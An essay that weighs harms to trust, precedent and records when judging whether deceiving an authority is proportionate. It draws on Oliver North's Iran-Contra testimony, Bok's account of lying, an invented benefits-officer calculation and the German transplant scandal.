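# Counting harms to trust and precedent when judging whether deceiving an authority is proportionate

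## What the usual weighing leaves out

People who work for institutions sometimes deceive them for a good cause. An official might mislead a legislature to protect an operation abroad, or a doctor might overstate a diagnosis so that an insurer will pay for treatment. Moral philosophers and lawyers judge such acts partly by proportionality, which requires that the harm an act does not be excessive in relation to the harm it prevents. The person who deceives usually counts only the harm prevented and the immediate harm done. The philosopher Sissela Bok criticised this way of counting as weighing a lie in isolation. It leaves out the trust that people lose when they discover the deception, the others who copy it, the false records it creates, and the damage to an institution that can no longer act on what its own agents report.

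### Oliver North's scale

In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration secretly sold missiles to Iran, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon. Staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president on foreign policy and defence, passed part of the profit to the Contras, rebels who were fighting the Sandinista government of Nicaragua. Congress had passed the Boland Amendment in October 1984, cutting off military funding for the Contras. Oliver North, a Marine lieutenant colonel on the NSC staff, ran both operations. In August 1986 he met eleven members of the House Intelligence Committee in the White House Situation Room and falsely told them that he had not raised funds for the Contras or given them military advice.

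North explained himself the following summer to the congressional committees investigating the affair. Brown University's *North on Lying to Congress* dates this testimony to 8 July 1987. In the university's transcript of the hearing, he admits to having misled the members "face to face" and says that he and his colleagues "had to weigh in the balance the difference between lives and lies".

He was fairly specific about the lives. He said that American lives were at stake when news leaked that the United States was mining Nicaraguan harbours, and that another leak had almost destroyed a channel of intelligence used against the hijackers of the cruise ship *Achille Lauro*. He had himself drawn people into the Contra operation who had published pamphlets in Managua, run radio broadcasts, flown aeroplanes or blown things up, and he worried about what would happen to them if Washington announced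 its part. He also wanted to keep help reaching the Contras and to save their facilities in three Central American countries, whose leaders he had promised complete discretion.

North said much less about the lies. He said that lying did not come easily to him and left a bad taste, but those are burdens on the liar. When John Nields, the lawyer questioning him, said that North had denied elected representatives the facts they needed for an important decision, North agreed and did not claim that his conduct was right. So he could see the harm to Congress when someone pointed it out, but he did not list any such harm among the things he had weighed.

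### What the investigators found missing

The *Report of the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1988) documents much of what the usual weighing leaves out, mostly inquiries that stopped because somebody believed what an official told them. In September 1985 Lee Hamilton, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, asked Robert McFarlane, then the national security adviser, about press reports that North was raising money for the Contras. McFarlane denied it. Committee members asked the question several ways and got the same answer. Hamilton said he was willing to take McFarlane at his word, and the committee dropped the matter. After North's denials the next August, Hamilton again said he was satisfied.

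Two telephone calls that North made in October 1986 show the same thing on a smaller scale. Nicaraguan forces had shot down a plane carrying supplies to the Contras, and both the Customs Service and the FBI had begun looking into Southern Air Transport, a charter airline connected with it. North told William Rosenblatt of the Customs Service that the airline's people were "good guys" who had done nothing illegal. Rosenblatt relied on this and narrowed his investigation to the aircraft and possible unlicensed arms exports. The congressional Iran-Contra committees concluded that a full investigation would have turned up payments for the Iran flights as well as the Contra shipments. North gave Oliver Revell of the FBI a similar assurance, but Revell asked his Miami office for a written briefing and obtained authority to open an official investigation. Revell was right to check, but an agency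 whose officials must check every colleague's word this way has to spend time and effort even on colleagues who are telling the truth.

North stressed to the hearing that he was now under oath and had not been in 1986. The committees did not think this made much difference. They wrote that "Congress must be able to rely on statements even if unsworn", and quoted the secretary of state, George Shultz, who had told them that "trust is the coin of the realm". They also wrote that an official with a secret to keep could have claimed a legal privilege and declined to answer.

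The Congressional Iran-Contra committees also worried about the example government sets. *Excerpts of the Report of Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1987) ends its summary of findings with Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis's warning that government teaches the whole people by what it does, and that "crime is contagious". Another harm was to the files. In testimony also held by Brown University, North admitted that he had helped create false chronologies of the arms sales and had made documents about a gift he received, recording an event that never took place.

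The majority of the committees rejected outright the idea that worthy ends justify officials in breaking the law, so all this should not be read as a corrected calculation. Anyone who agrees with the majority has no need to weigh harms against benefits. The majority also did not accept that security was the motive for the deception. North testified that the press in the Soviet Union, Cuba and Nicaragua knew about his operation, and the committees believed that the NSC staff had hidden it to keep Congress from learning that the staff were getting around the Boland Amendment.

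The minority report is therefore the more telling evidence. Eight Republican members signed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran-Contra Affair*, and they denied that there had been any constitutional crisis. They thought nearly everything the NSC staff had done for the Contras was legal. They also accepted North's estimate of the benefit, writing that the Contras would have faced annihilation without the money the staff helped to raise. Yet in the minority chapters that the Congressional Iran-Contra committees published alongside the main report, they said that the long-term costs "seem not to have been adequately considered", and that it was "self-defeating" to think deceiving Congress could sustain so important a programme. The costs they had in mind were largely political, since the policy needed lasting public support that secrecy could not build. The majority was concerned with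 damage to the ability of one branch of government to believe another.

Hamilton put a version of the minority's point to North in person. He said, in remarks printed in the Los Angeles Times' *The Iran-Contra Hearings*, that North's actions had thrown the president into the worst crisis of his presidency and had probably damaged the causes North wanted to promote. These harms come only if the deception is discovered, so someone deciding beforehand whether to lie to save lives can easily count them as zero by assuming that nobody will find out.

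The courts did not settle whether North's deception was proportionate. A jury convicted him on three of twelve counts in May 1989, but according to History on the Net, the convictions did not stand because he had testified to Congress under immunity. That ruling concerned only the use of evidence.

### The terms

Deceiving an authority means intentionally causing a superior, a court, an agency or some other body with a claim on one's honesty to believe something false. North's dealings with Congress and the Customs Service fit this definition, but some of his other lies do not. He told the hearing that he had lied every time he met the Iranians, and that he had lied to Richard Secord, the retired general who ran the supply network, to keep him on the project. Those lies may have been wrong, but neither the Iranians nor Secord had authority over him.

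A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to mislead, but people can also deceive without lying. Elliott Abrams, an assistant secretary of state, testified that members of Congress who failed to ask "exactly the right question, using exactly the right words" would not get the right answers about money from foreign governments. An official who answers that way can leave a committee with a false belief without saying anything false. An open refusal to answer is different, because the committee then knows that it has not learned the truth and can decide what to do about it. It therefore matters that North and his colleagues could have claimed a privilege.

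The immediate harm of a deception is the harm it does to the people it directly affects, leaving aside any harm from discovery, imitation or later distrust. It is the part of the total harm that almost everyone remembers to count.

Trust is the belief that someone's word is reliable. Trust and reliability often go together, but either can exist without the other. Hamilton trusted McFarlane when they met in September 1985, and continued to for more than a year, although McFarlane's word on this subject was not reliable. Conversely, an honest successor may find after a scandal that nobody believes him.

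Institutional reliance is an institution's ability to act on what its agents report without checking everything. It requires both trust and reliability. An institution that does not trust its agents will check their reports anyway, and one that trusts unreliable agents will act on false reports, as the Customs Service did.

The precedent effect of a deception is the change it makes in how likely others, or the same agent, are to deceive later. North's testimony to the committees suggests such an effect. He said he went into the 1986 meeting with the same kind of understanding he had when he prepared misleading memoranda in 1985. His presentation closely followed letters that McFarlane had sent to Congress in 1985, and afterwards John Poindexter, who had succeeded McFarlane, sent North a note reading "well done". It is hard to say how much the earlier deception contributed, because North had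 the same motive in both years and might have misled the members without any example to follow.

Necessity (no less harmful means would have worked) and last resort (the honest routes had failed or were closed) are separate conditions from proportionality. The reasoning below assumes that the deceiver has met both.

### The benefits officer

North's case is a poor one for working out how to count harms to trust and precedent, because it involves a war, a constitutional quarrel, and disputed facts about both the benefits and the harms of the deception. A small invented case is easier to handle.

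Suppose a public office with 1,000 officers decides claims for housing support. One officer receives a claim a day after the deadline. The rules require the office to refuse it, and the family that filed it will lose its home if the office does. The officer enters the previous day's date, so the office pays and the family keeps its home. The entry is a lie because the officer knows the date is wrong and wants the office to believe it, and the office is the authority being deceived.

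Put the harm prevented at 100 units and the immediate cost at 2, which can stand for the public money spent on a claim that came in late. The balance is then

100 − 2 = +98.

The units are invented, because nobody could measure the loss of a home on the same scale as a day's lateness in a file. The figures only show which quantities someone judging the act needs, and how much changing one of them affects the answer. On the simplest reading of proportionality, a harm is excessive once it is larger than the harm prevented, which puts the balance below zero. A stricter judge might want a margin above zero. At +98, the officer's deception is proportionate on either reading unless the margin is enormous, and most people who hear the story would probably say that the officer did the right thing.

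The sum so far leaves out the office's reliance on its officers' entries, which it accepts unchecked on 100,000 files a year, about 100 for each officer. It pays this family because an officer wrote down a date, and it pays or refuses everyone else on the same basis. The omitted harms would have to exceed 98 units to reverse the balance, but spread over one year's files, 98 units is slightly less than a thousandth of a unit per file. A loss too small to notice on any particular file could therefore add up to outweigh a family's home. This does not show that one backdated claim causes such a loss. It may well cause none, in which case the +98 stands.

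Anyone judging the officer therefore has to ask which harms count besides the 2 units, and how much trust would be damaged if the office found out. If other officers followed the example, which of them would cause further harm, and would they choose their cases as well as this officer did? Which harms would remain if nobody ever found out? The answers also depend on whether we are judging this one entry or the practice of making such entries. Finally, how valuable is the office, does it deserve to be able to rely on its officers, and how much should all of this weigh against the family's home?

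## Listing the harms: Bok's account of what lies cost

Philosophers were listing the indirect harms of wrongdoing long before Bok wrote about lies. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Jeremy Bentham (1789) divided the mischief of an act into two parts. Primary mischief falls on identifiable people, namely the victim and those who suffer because the victim does. Secondary mischief extends to a whole community, or to some other group whose members can't be identified in advance. In his example of a highway robbery, the primary mischief is the loss to the victim and to the victim's creditor and son, who each expected some of the money. The secondary mischief includes the worry other travellers feel about the same road when newspapers report the robbery, which Bentham called "alarm". It also includes the real risk that they will be robbed too, which he called "danger".

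One robbery may lead to others, by the same robber or by other people, by putting the idea into someone's head and making robbery seem easy. Bentham pointed out that the first robbery cannot supply a motive for the second, since the second robber's profit would be the same without it. But it may weaken what holds people back. Each robbery that goes unpunished makes punishment look less certain, and each robber shows everyone else that he, at least, is not ashamed.

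Danger is the harm we expect from the precedent effect. Alarm corresponds less exactly to lost trust, because alarm is a feeling, while the main harm to an office that stops trusting its officers is having to check their work. Bentham insisted that either can occur without the other. A scandal over one false entry might make an office check a thousand honest officers, or false entries might spread through an office whose managers suspect nothing.

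Another of Bentham's cases, in which a man does not pay his share of a tax, is much closer to that of the benefits officer. No identifiable person suffers, so there is no alarm. Bentham admitted that the government might well have provided the same services without this one small sum. But he argued that if everyone stopped paying, there would be no courts and no defence, and he concluded that the mischief of not paying is remote and uncertain but immense in extent. He moved rather quickly from the effects of everyone not paying to the effect of a single man's nonpayment.

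Bentham also noticed that an act with bad primary effects can have good secondary ones, as when punishment hurts the offender but deters others. Anyone listing a deception's effects this way should therefore include the good its example might do. A colleague who saw the backdated claim might start looking for lawful ways to help families who file late.

### The presumption against lying

Bok's *Lying: Moral Choice in Public and Private Life* (1978) begins from her principle of veracity, a strong presumption against lying that a liar needs good reasons to overcome. Robert Fullinwider, in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, reconstructs her argument for it in two steps. The first is that everyone benefits from the practice of telling the truth. If people did not usually tell the truth, we would each have to find out everything for ourselves, and we would mostly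 fail, because learning how to find things out means believing teachers and books. The second is that lying is unfair. A lie works only because most people are truthful, so a liar benefits from the practice while leaving others to keep it going, and she has no excuse for this unless she thinks she is special.

The second step does not fit well when someone lies for a good cause. The benefits officer gains nothing from his lie, and he might sincerely want every other officer to do the same for a family in that position. The first step fits him better, because the office cannot find out everything for itself either.

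Bok also thought that people easily find good reasons for a lie they are planning but seldom accept any for a lie they discover they have believed. In Bill Moyers's television interview *Sissela Bok*, she used this difference to explain why Oliver North became a hero to many Americans. People who worry about lies usually picture themselves as the deceived patient or spouse, but in this case they pictured themselves as North. She guessed that enough of them did not care if he lied to Iranians or to members of Congress, so they never asked what would happen if more lies followed, "perhaps to us next time".

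### Three hidden risks

In *The Burden of Deceit in Public Life*, Bok (2006) said that the most serious mistake people make about lies is to weigh a lie in isolation, because this leaves out three "hidden risks". These risks are to the liar, to the liar's colleagues and institution, and to trust in general.

Liars who are found out lose reputation and credibility. Bok thought that liars underestimate this loss because they overestimate their own good will and their chances of escaping detection. Undetected lies do harm too, because the liar's scruples may wear down until more lies seem necessary and fewer seem wrong. Some experimental evidence supports this. In *The Consequences of Dishonesty*, Wiltermuth, Newman and Raj describe a study that paid people for a task over three rounds. Those whose reward rose gradually were twice as likely to overstate their performance in the last round as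 those whose reward jumped suddenly or started at its highest level. They were cheating for money, however, and Wiltermuth and colleagues list as an open question whether people who tell kind lies go on to tell selfish ones.

The second risk is that the public will distrust everyone who does the same job. Bok told Moyers that most public officials are trustworthy and that it was "terribly wrong-headed" to lose confidence in all of them because of the few who make the news. If she is right, much of this harm falls on honest officials.

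Bok called the third risk the most remote from the liar's mind. Other people imitate a lie, retaliate for it, or deceive first because they expect to be deceived, which she called preventive duplicity. As lies spread, suspicion grows and people find it harder to meet needs they share. *The Truth, the Partial Truth, Something Like the Truth, So Help Me God*, an essay in *Dialogue*, quotes the passage of *Lying* in which she compares trust to the air we breathe and the water we drink. A June 1978 review of the book in The New York Review of Books picked out her discussion of placebos as an example of how a practice can grow. Doctors who give sugar pills to unwitting patients can come to give them less harmless drugs, and the deception can spread from treatment to experiments.

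Bok's best example of a liar who misjudged the harm is President Eisenhower. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane 1,300 miles inside its territory. Eisenhower authorised a spokesman to say that the plane had been studying the weather. When the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, released a photograph of the captured pilot, Eisenhower had to admit that this was false. Khrushchev then walked out of the Paris summit that Eisenhower had worked hard on. Eisenhower said later that he had "not realized how high a price we would pay for that lie".

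The flight itself probably caused some of that damage, since Khrushchev had the pilot whatever Washington said. The example also does not show how often liars misjudge, because presidents do not usually express regret in public for lies that remain undiscovered. Bok's explanation of why liars misjudge the harm is plausible, but her evidence is mostly lies that went badly.

### The burden of deceit

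Bok borrowed the title of her lecture from public health. Researchers who study the "burden of disease" add up the death and disability in a population and estimate how much of it comes from risk factors such as tobacco or poor sanitation. Bok suggested thinking about deceit in the same way, as a burden on a whole community with sources that people can identify and reduce. This approach is useful when each act does very little harm. A doctor who studied only single cigarettes, for example, would conclude that smoking is safe, because one cigarette hardly ever kills anyone.

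Bok thought the two burdens could make each other worse. The 1918 influenza pandemic reached the United States in wartime, when the law punished critics of the government and newspapers stayed cheerful. No national official publicly acknowledged the danger. People grew sceptical of what officials told them, and Bok believed freer criticism might have saved thousands of lives. This is more an example of secrecy than of lying, since as far as she could tell President Wilson never lied outright about the epidemic.

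The comparison fails on measurement because epidemiologists can count deaths and years of disability, but lost trust has no comparable unit. Bok can therefore say where to look for the harm of a small lie, but not how great it is.

### Which lies Bok allows

Bok allowed that some lies could be justified. She proposed three steps for someone who thinks that a good purpose requires a lie. The first is to look for a way to achieve the purpose without deceiving anyone. If the would-be liar knows of one, the lie is unjustified, even when it would save a life. The second is to set out the moral reasons for the lie and the arguments against it. The third, the publicity test, is to ask how a public of reasonable people, including the people deceived, would respond to those arguments.

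In Fullinwider's account of the procedure, people first examine their own conscience, then consult friends, colleagues, and people who differ from them in outlook and experience. He admits that people usually cannot consult others before they lie, so they have to imagine what the others would say. The test is then applied by the person who is thinking of lying, whose judgment Bok distrusts. Consulting others when possible is supposed to train people to imagine their responses when it is not.

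The test applies to the liar's reasons and does not require anyone to announce a lie beforehand. But it excludes the exceptions that the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought might be right only if they stayed secret.

Lies to persecutors pass the test, since Bok saw no problem in openly defending a policy of lying to persecutors who are searching for their victims. In *Lying* she also accepted lies when innocent lives are at stake and only a lie can deflect the danger. She thought such lies still carry hidden risks, and she warned against losing sight of the harm to trust and to the liar. Presumably a reasonable public would consider that harm and still approve of the lie.

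She did not base this permission on the idea that wicked people have no right to the truth. The philosopher James Martineau thought that robbers, assassins and armed enemies stand outside the "commonwealth of truth". According to the New York Review of Books, Bok replied that people who think this way about their enemies see no reason to look for alternatives to lying. North illustrates this: he spoke of lives at stake, as someone hiding a refugee might, but he could have openly declined to answer Congress, so his lies fail at the first step.

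### The officer's full list

The benefits officer does better than North at the first step, because his case assumes he has no honest way left to save the family's home. The table below applies Bok's list of harms to the officer's backdated entry. Only the first harm is certain, and the others are possible.

| Harm | What it could be in this case | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate cost | The office pays a claim that its rules exclude | Nothing more |
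| The officer's credibility | Managers stop believing the dates on his other files, about 100 a year | They find out |
| The officer's scruples | He backdates the next late claim more readily, for a family in less trouble | Nothing more |
| Colleagues and the office | Managers and the public doubt the other 999 officers | They find out |
| Trust in general | People believe public offices a little less | The story spreads |
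| Imitation | Another officer backdates a claim, perhaps for a friend | A colleague hears of it |
| Preventive duplicity | Managers announce a false, earlier deadline because they expect officers to cheat | Managers suspect cheating |
| Retaliation | Claimants whom the office refused for lateness falsify their own forms | They hear of it |

The sum that came to +98 included only the first row. Most of the harms in the other rows depend on someone finding out, but that person need not be a manager. A colleague who finds out could imitate the deception.

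Bok's list has no separate entry for false records, but it needs one. The wrong date stays in the file, where it can mislead an auditor or anyone who later studies how the office works. Suppose many officers quietly backdate claims from families in trouble. The office's figures will then show hardly any such families missing the deadline, so managers will see no need for a grace period. The officers, though acting out of kindness, will have hidden the best evidence against the rule. This harm occurs without anyone discovering the lie and lasts only until someone does.

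The publicity test is awkward for the officer. A reasonable public might well agree that a family should not lose its home over one day, but that is a reason to change the deadline, which the office could do openly. The officer hardly needs to deceive his managers if they would accept his reasons. If they would reject them, he has to explain why their objection is unreasonable, and he cannot simply leave them out of the public he imagines. He might have a good answer, for instance that the managers are bound by a law they also think cruel. Lying to a persecutor doesn't raise this difficulty, because nobody expects to reform him by showing him the argument.

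### Costs without weights

Bok names costs but does not say how much they weigh, as the Michigan Law Review noted about *Lying*. Two people could accept every row of the table and still disagree completely about the officer. If one of them puts the additional harms at 5 units and the other puts them at 500, the balance is

98 − 5 = +93 for the first, and 98 − 500 = −402 for the second.

Both have followed her advice to look beyond the isolated case. The publicity test does not settle their disagreement either, because a reasonable public would also need to know how likely discovery is and how many officers would copy the entry.

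A long list also makes it easy to count one harm twice. If the office finds the false date and begins checking every officer's files, the cost of the checking could be listed under harm to the officer's colleagues or harm to trust in general, but it is the same money. Imitation and distrust also overlap, since the harm done by an imitator includes any distrust that imitator causes. One also can't safely divide the total harm by the number of lies to find the harm done by each. The economist Roy Harrod, whom Bok reprints, argued that many lies together can do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.

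The philosopher David Nyberg doubted that the additional harms are usually large. According to the *Dialogue* essay, he rejected the idea that lies topple trust like a row of dominoes. He thought most people would go on telling the truth most of the time, as a voluntary contribution to society, and he wanted to judge each deception in its own circumstances. Everyday life gives his view some support, since society has not fallen apart even though, as Wiltermuth and colleagues report, people lie in as many as a fifth of their interactions. But they also report that people lie about their feelings more than about anything else. A society can tolerate many lies of that kind and still depend on its officials to record facts such as dates correctly.

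### Well-meant lies that raise trust

Bok assumed that lies damage trust once people suspect them. Emma Levine and Maurice Schweitzer tested that assumption in *Prosocial lies* (2015). They thought earlier research had confused deception with selfishness, because the liars it studied had usually lied for their own gain.

The first experiment used 121 people online. Each participant had a partner who knew that a coin had landed on heads and could report either heads or tails. If the participant chose heads, the partner received $2 and the participant received nothing. If the participant chose tails, the partner received $1.75 and the participant $1. A partner who lied was therefore giving up 25 cents so that the participant could have a dollar. Participants learned all of this only after choosing. They then decided whether to keep a dollar or pass it to the same partner, who would receive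 three dollars and could keep it all or return half. Of those whose partner had lied, 56% passed the dollar, compared with 32% of those whose partner had told the truth.

Gratitude does not explain the difference. In another experiment, with 257 people, the lie had helped somebody else, and 39% trusted the liar while 21% trusted a truth-teller. But the truth-tellers in both experiments had also been selfish. When Levine and Schweitzer separated selfishness from honesty in a study of 312 people, 47% trusted generous partners and 25% trusted selfish ones, and whether the partner had lied made no significant difference.

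All these participants were deciding whether a partner would treat them kindly. A superior who reads a report usually wants to know whether it is true, and the last experiment, with 457 people, addressed this. Participants learned that their partner had played the coin game four times, either lying every time to help the other player or telling the truth every time. Some then played the game with the dollar. Others played a new game in which the partner knew whether a jar held an odd or even amount of money and sent them a message about it. Participants earned $1.50 for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. They could rely on the message or pay 50 cents to check it, while the partner earned most by sending a false message that the participant believed. Checking guaranteed participants $1, so relying on the message paid better on average only if it had more than a two-thirds chance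 of being true.

The results reversed between the two games. With the dollar, 57% trusted the well-meaning liar and 40% the honest partner. With the jar, 37% relied on the liar and 57% on the honest partner. In an earlier trial, where participants knew nothing about their partner, 31% relied on the message, which is not significantly different from the 37% for the liar. The comparison is rough because the earlier trial used different participants, but it suggests that people treated a known liar with good intentions much as they would treat a stranger, and placed more confidence in someone with an honest record.

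An office reading a date on a file is in the same position as the people with the jar. If its managers discover what the officer did, they may think he is kind and still check his files. Wiltermuth and colleagues suggest that the goodwill a kind lie earns may more than make up for the lost confidence in the liar's honesty. That may be true among friends, but an office deciding claims cannot use goodwill in place of accurate dates.

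The experiments probably make the officer's lie look better than it should. In all of the well-meant lies that Levine and Schweitzer studied, the liar was trying to help the person deceived. The officer deceives the office to help someone else, and the office bears the harm. The participants also knew why their partner had lied, and the two researchers warn that motives are often harder to judge outside the laboratory. A manager who finds a false date in a file does not know whether the officer wrote it to save a family's home or because somebody paid him.

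## Estimating the damage to trust if the deception is discovered

A manager who finds one false date may stop believing the other dates too. Anyone judging the officer beforehand has to estimate how likely that is and how much harm it would do. Some philosophers have thought that every lie does some harm, whether or not anybody finds out. In *What Utilitarianism Is*, the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill (1863) wrote that any deviation from truth, even an unintentional one, helps to weaken "the trustworthiness of human assertion". He thought social well-being depended on this trustworthiness more than on anything else. He said that someone who damages it for his own or another person's convenience acts like one of mankind's worst enemies.

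Mill allowed exceptions, chiefly for withholding a fact when this would save somebody, especially somebody other than the speaker, from "great and unmerited evil", and when the fact can be withheld only by denying it. His examples are information that a criminal wants and bad news that might harm a dangerously ill person. The benefits officer could probably claim this exception, since losing a home is a great evil and a family hardly deserves it for being one day late. But Mill wanted people to recognise the exception openly and define its limits, so that it would do as little damage as possible to their reliance on each other's word. He expected them to set those limits by using the principle of utility to weigh one good against the other. That requires some estimate of how much reliance a single lie destroys, which he did not give.

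### One lie among millions

One could object that a single deception does no damage to trust. People make so many statements every day that one more false one will not change how far anybody believes the rest. Mill's word "trustworthiness" obscures this because it could mean either reliability or trust. A false date in one of the office's 100,000 files makes the files negligibly less reliable, but it does not affect the trust of managers who never hear of it.

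Philosophers have answered this kind of objection, mostly while writing about other subjects. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits robbing a hundred villagers, each of whom has a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. If every bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no bandit makes a difference that any villager could notice, but all the villagers go hungry. Glover thought that each bandit did as much harm as if he had stolen one whole lunch. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit listed ignoring small chances among the common mistakes in moral arithmetic. He argued that we can usually ignore a tiny chance of doing harm, but not when the harm would fall on very many people or when we take the chance very many times.

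Shelly Kagan developed the point about chances in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25. Only every 25th purchase triggers an order, so most customers have no effect on how many chickens farmers raise. A customer who doesn't know where she stands in the sequence has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, so on average she causes the suffering of one. Kagan thought that whenever many small acts together do harm, there must be a trigger of this kind.

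The same reply applies to lies, in that most do no damage to trust and a few do a great deal. A liar who can't tell in advance which kind his lie will be should use the average damage as his estimate.

Julia Nefsky answered Kagan the same year in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm*. She doubted that there is always a trigger. If we take grains from a heap of sand one at a time, the heap eventually disappears, but it seems wrong to say that some particular grain made the difference. Similarly, there may be no particular lie that destroys public trust in general. She also doubted that the expected harm is always high enough to condemn the act, even when a trigger exists. An office might expect a few false dates every year and do nothing until it found an unusual number. One more would then almost never prompt a response, and its expected harm could be close to nothing.

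Nefsky's doubt about triggers is a serious problem for Mill's claim about human assertion as a whole, but less of one for the benefits office, where a manager either finds the false date or does not, and then either orders a recheck or does not. Her other doubt applies fully to the office. The argument from small chances shows that the officer can't dismiss the harm to trust just because it is unlikely, but the size of that harm depends on the figures.

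### The estimate for the benefits office

The expected loss of trust is the chance of discovery multiplied by the loss if discovery happens. Suppose that managers who found the backdated claim would recheck a year's files, all 100,000 of them, at a cost of 0.02 units each. The loss would be

100,000 × 0.02 = 2,000 units,

or as much as twenty families losing their homes. This is less extravagant than it sounds. If a recheck takes ten minutes, 100,000 of them would occupy about ten officers for a year, and the families whose claims had to wait would bear a cost as well.

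If *p* is the chance of discovery, the officer's balance falls from +98 to

98 − 2,000*p*,

which reaches zero when *p* is 4.9%.

| Chance of discovery | Expected loss of trust | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | +78 |
| 5% | 100 | −2 |
| 10% | 200 | −102 |

Every row describes the same lie and the same family. An officer who puts the chance of discovery at 3% gets a balance of +38 and concludes that he should backdate the claim, while one who puts it at 7% gets −42 and concludes that he should not. Few people can tell those two chances apart by intuition. If Bok is right that liars overestimate their chances of escaping detection, an officer who relies on intuition will tend to decide in favor of lying.

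He can better estimate the chance of discovery by asking how many files auditors sample each year, whether the family's email or envelope carries the true date, and how many people know when the claim arrived. He should also consider how long the office keeps its files, because a 1% chance of discovery each year adds up to almost 10% over ten years, well above 4.9%.

Discovery could also undo the good the lie did. If managers found the false date soon enough to take the money back, the family would lose its home, and the officer would have caused the recheck for nothing. Allowing for this lowers the break-even chance of discovery only slightly, from 4.9% to about 4.7%, because the harm from the recheck is much larger than the benefit.

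A recheck would also do some good, because officers going through 100,000 files would find honest mistakes and perhaps other people's frauds. If these discoveries offset half the loss, the net loss would be 1,000 units and the officer's lie would break even at 9.8%.

The weakest part of the estimate is the assumption that managers would doubt every officer after finding one false date. If they rechecked only this officer's 100 files, the loss would be 2 units, and his balance would still be +96 even if discovery were certain. Whether the lie is proportionate therefore depends heavily on how far distrust spreads. An invented example can't show how far it would spread, but there are documented cases in which people discovered that professionals had been deceiving an authority that relied on them.

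### The German transplant scandal

In Germany, doctors report the condition of patients who need a liver to Eurotransplant, an international organisation that allocates organs from dead donors and has to rely on those reports. A scandal that became public in 2012 began when an anonymous caller told the Deutsche Stiftung Organtransplantation (DSO), which coordinates organ donation in Germany, about improper practices at the university hospital in Göttingen. Rehsmann (2023), in *A revealing scandal*, reports that investigators found doctors there had falsified records in 75% of the cases examined. The records listed some patients as being on dialysis when they were not, which made their need look more urgent. Other patients had tumours too advanced for the accepted criteria, or had not gone six months without alcohol, as the rules then required.

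The German Medical Association's monitoring commission then audited every transplant programme in the country. It found manipulation in three more liver programmes, and at one of them 32% of cases were affected.

Prosecutors charged the chief transplant surgeon at Göttingen with eleven counts of homicide and three of causing bodily harm resulting in death. A state court acquitted him in 2015, and a federal court confirmed the acquittal in 2017. Falsifying the data had not been a crime when he did it, and nobody could establish that particular patients had died because of it. The courts also held that some of the Medical Association's rules were unconstitutional, including the six-month rule, because it shut people out of treatment that could save their lives.

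The evidence is mixed on whether the doctors lied to save their patients. A transplant surgeon at another of the clinics told Rehsmann that the hospital's board had pushed for more operations, and that surgeons won recognition from colleagues for how many transplants they did rather than how many patients survived. His clinic had gone from 47 liver transplants a year to 85. He thought vanity had a lot to do with it. At Göttingen there was also a financial incentive. Fear of closure does not seem to be the explanation, because sociologists who compared the clinics found manipulation only at those that already had good standing, and none at those struggling to reach the minimum number of transplants.

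Whatever the doctors' motives, their deception did little good to weigh against the damage to trust. When a falsified record got one patient a liver, somebody else on the list did not get it. Unless the favoured patient needed it more, the deception only moved a benefit from one patient to another, so even a small loss of donors would make the whole practice harmful.

The number of deceased donors fell by 12.8% in 2012, to 1,046, and then to 876 in 2013, according to *Effectiveness of Organ Donation Information Campaigns in Germany* (Terbonssen, Settmacher and colleagues, 2015). *Evaluation of underidentification of potential organ donors in German hospitals* (Esser, Kolbrink and colleagues, 2020) gives figures for 2016 and 2017. DSO press releases cover 2020 and 2021, and the foundation's *Organspende und Transplantation in Deutschland* (2026) covers the three most recent full years.

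| Year | Deceased organ donors in Germany |
|---|---|
| 2011 | about 1,200 |
| 2012 | 1,046 |
| 2013 | 876 |
| 2016 | 857 |
| 2017 | 797 |
| 2020 | 913 |
| 2021 | 933 |
| 2023 | 965 |
| 2024 | 953 |
| 2025 | 985 |

The 2025 figure is the highest since 2012, according to DSO's *Organspendezahlen 2025 auf höchstem Stand seit 2012, dennoch weiterhin großer Bedarf*. *Mehr Menschen spenden Organe für Transplantation* (Kemper, 2026) reports another slight rise in the first five months of 2026. But Germany still has fewer donors than in the year of the scandal.

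### Whether distrust caused the fall

There are several reasons to doubt that the scandal alone explains these figures, though many people in Germany believe the public stopped donating because it learned that doctors had cheated.

Organ donations in Germany were already falling when the scandal broke. Martínez-López, McLaughlin and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping trust relationships in organ donation and transplantation*, date the start of the decline to around the beginning of 2010 and note that there is only limited evidence that greater trust leads people to donate more. They still think it plausible that the scandal made the decline worse, and they cite research showing that donations were growing elsewhere in Europe over the same years. That comparison suggests a problem particular to Germany, but it doesn't show that the scandal was the cause.

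Esser and colleagues note that official surveys showed stable and high support for donation, and that the share of Germans holding a donor card almost doubled over the decade. These figures are weaker evidence of trust than they seem, because people who tell a pollster that donation is a good thing could still be suspicious of transplant doctors at a relative's deathbed. *How Large is the Potential of Brain Dead Donors* (Englbrecht, Schrader and colleagues, 2023) studied 300 potential donors at seven university hospitals from June 2020. In a national survey that year, 82% of people had a positive attitude to donation, but doctors in these hospitals obtained consent in only 37% of cases. Relatives had to decide for most of the patients, and a third of those relatives agreed. Englbrecht and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether the scandal still influences families.

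A different explanation is that hospitals stopped reporting people who could have donated. Esser and colleagues had already found that the number of potential donors rose by 13.9% between 2010 and 2015 while hospitals reported 18.6% fewer of them. They later used German hospitals' billing records for 2016 to count 28,087 patients who had died with brain damage and met the basic conditions for donation. This count includes many patients who could not have donated, since a case-by-case check of similar patients found that only about a tenth could have become donors. But hospitals contacted the DSO about only 2,193 patients that year, and 857 of them donated. Rates also varied widely between hospitals, which a nationwide loss of trust could not easily explain.

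In the seven hospitals they studied, Englbrecht and colleagues found that the main obstacle to donation was refusal rather than hospitals overlooking donors. The two findings may be compatible, because all seven were university hospitals, and Esser and colleagues found the biggest shortfall in hospitals without a neurosurgery department, which reported potential donors much less often.

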